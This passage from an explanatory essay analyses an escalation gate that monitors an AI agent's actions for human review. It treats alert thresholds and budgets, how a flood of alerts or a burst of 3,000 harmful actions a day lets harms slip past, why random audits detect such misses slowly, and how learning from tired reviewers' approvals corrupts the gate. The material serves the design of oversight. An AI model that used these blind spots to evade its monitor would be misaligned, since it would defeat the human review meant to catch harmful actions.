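| Before the change | 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| After the change, same threshold | 21,000 | 52 | 48 |
| After the change, 1,000 alerts allowed | 1,000 | 2 or 3 | 97 or 98 |

The number of alerts looks normal again, but the gate misses almost all harmful actions. It would miss fewer if the renamed folders looked only slightly strange, because the cases that were already novel would still score highest. A budget also fails when the number of harmful actions rises. If an attack produces 3,000 in a day, the gate still escalates only 1,000 actions.

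The operator would have trouble noticing the extra misses. Suppose reviewers also check 100 random actions a day from those the gate allowed. They would find a missed harmful action about once every ten days, compared with about once every 16 days before the change, so they would need months of checks to be confident that something had gone wrong.

When the number of reviewers is fixed, each review displaces another. Reviewers should spend their time where a minute of review is expected to prevent the most loss, rather than where models disagree most. Separate time budgets for different kinds of action would at least keep reviews of renamed folders from displacing reviews of bank transfers. If the threshold suddenly has to rise to keep reviews within budget, somebody should find out what has changed.

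### Reviewing novel cases in order to learn

So far, the cost rule has counted only the harm that a review prevents today. A review of a novel case can also prevent mistakes and false alarms later, because the system can learn from the answer. If that is worth *V*, the gate should escalate when

*p* × *rH* + *V* > *c*

Disagreement can be a good way to choose training examples, as in DADAgger, and this is the best argument for escalating novel cases that are probably safe. In the example of the renamed folders, a reviewer who recognises the new names could resolve 20,000 daily alerts at once.

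A reviewer's explanation matters as much as the verdict. If reviewers approve 20 randomly chosen actions on renamed folders without saying why, the approvals rule out only a harm rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 approvals. But if one reviewer explains that only the names have changed, and someone confirms this, the gate can ignore the new names.

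*V* is zero if nobody uses the answers to retrain the models or change the gate's rules. Tired reviewers can also give the gate bad data. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A gate that learned from their approvals could classify actions they had never read as trusted.

The gate can also sometimes learn without stopping the agent. If an action is easy to undo, the agent can carry it out and a reviewer can label it later. Only actions whose expected harm justifies a review have to wait for one. Some of the later reviews should cover randomly chosen actions, because random requests for help beat uncertainty-based ones in the CoinRun experiment, and a gate that learns only from disagreements gets no corrections where its models agree and are wrong.
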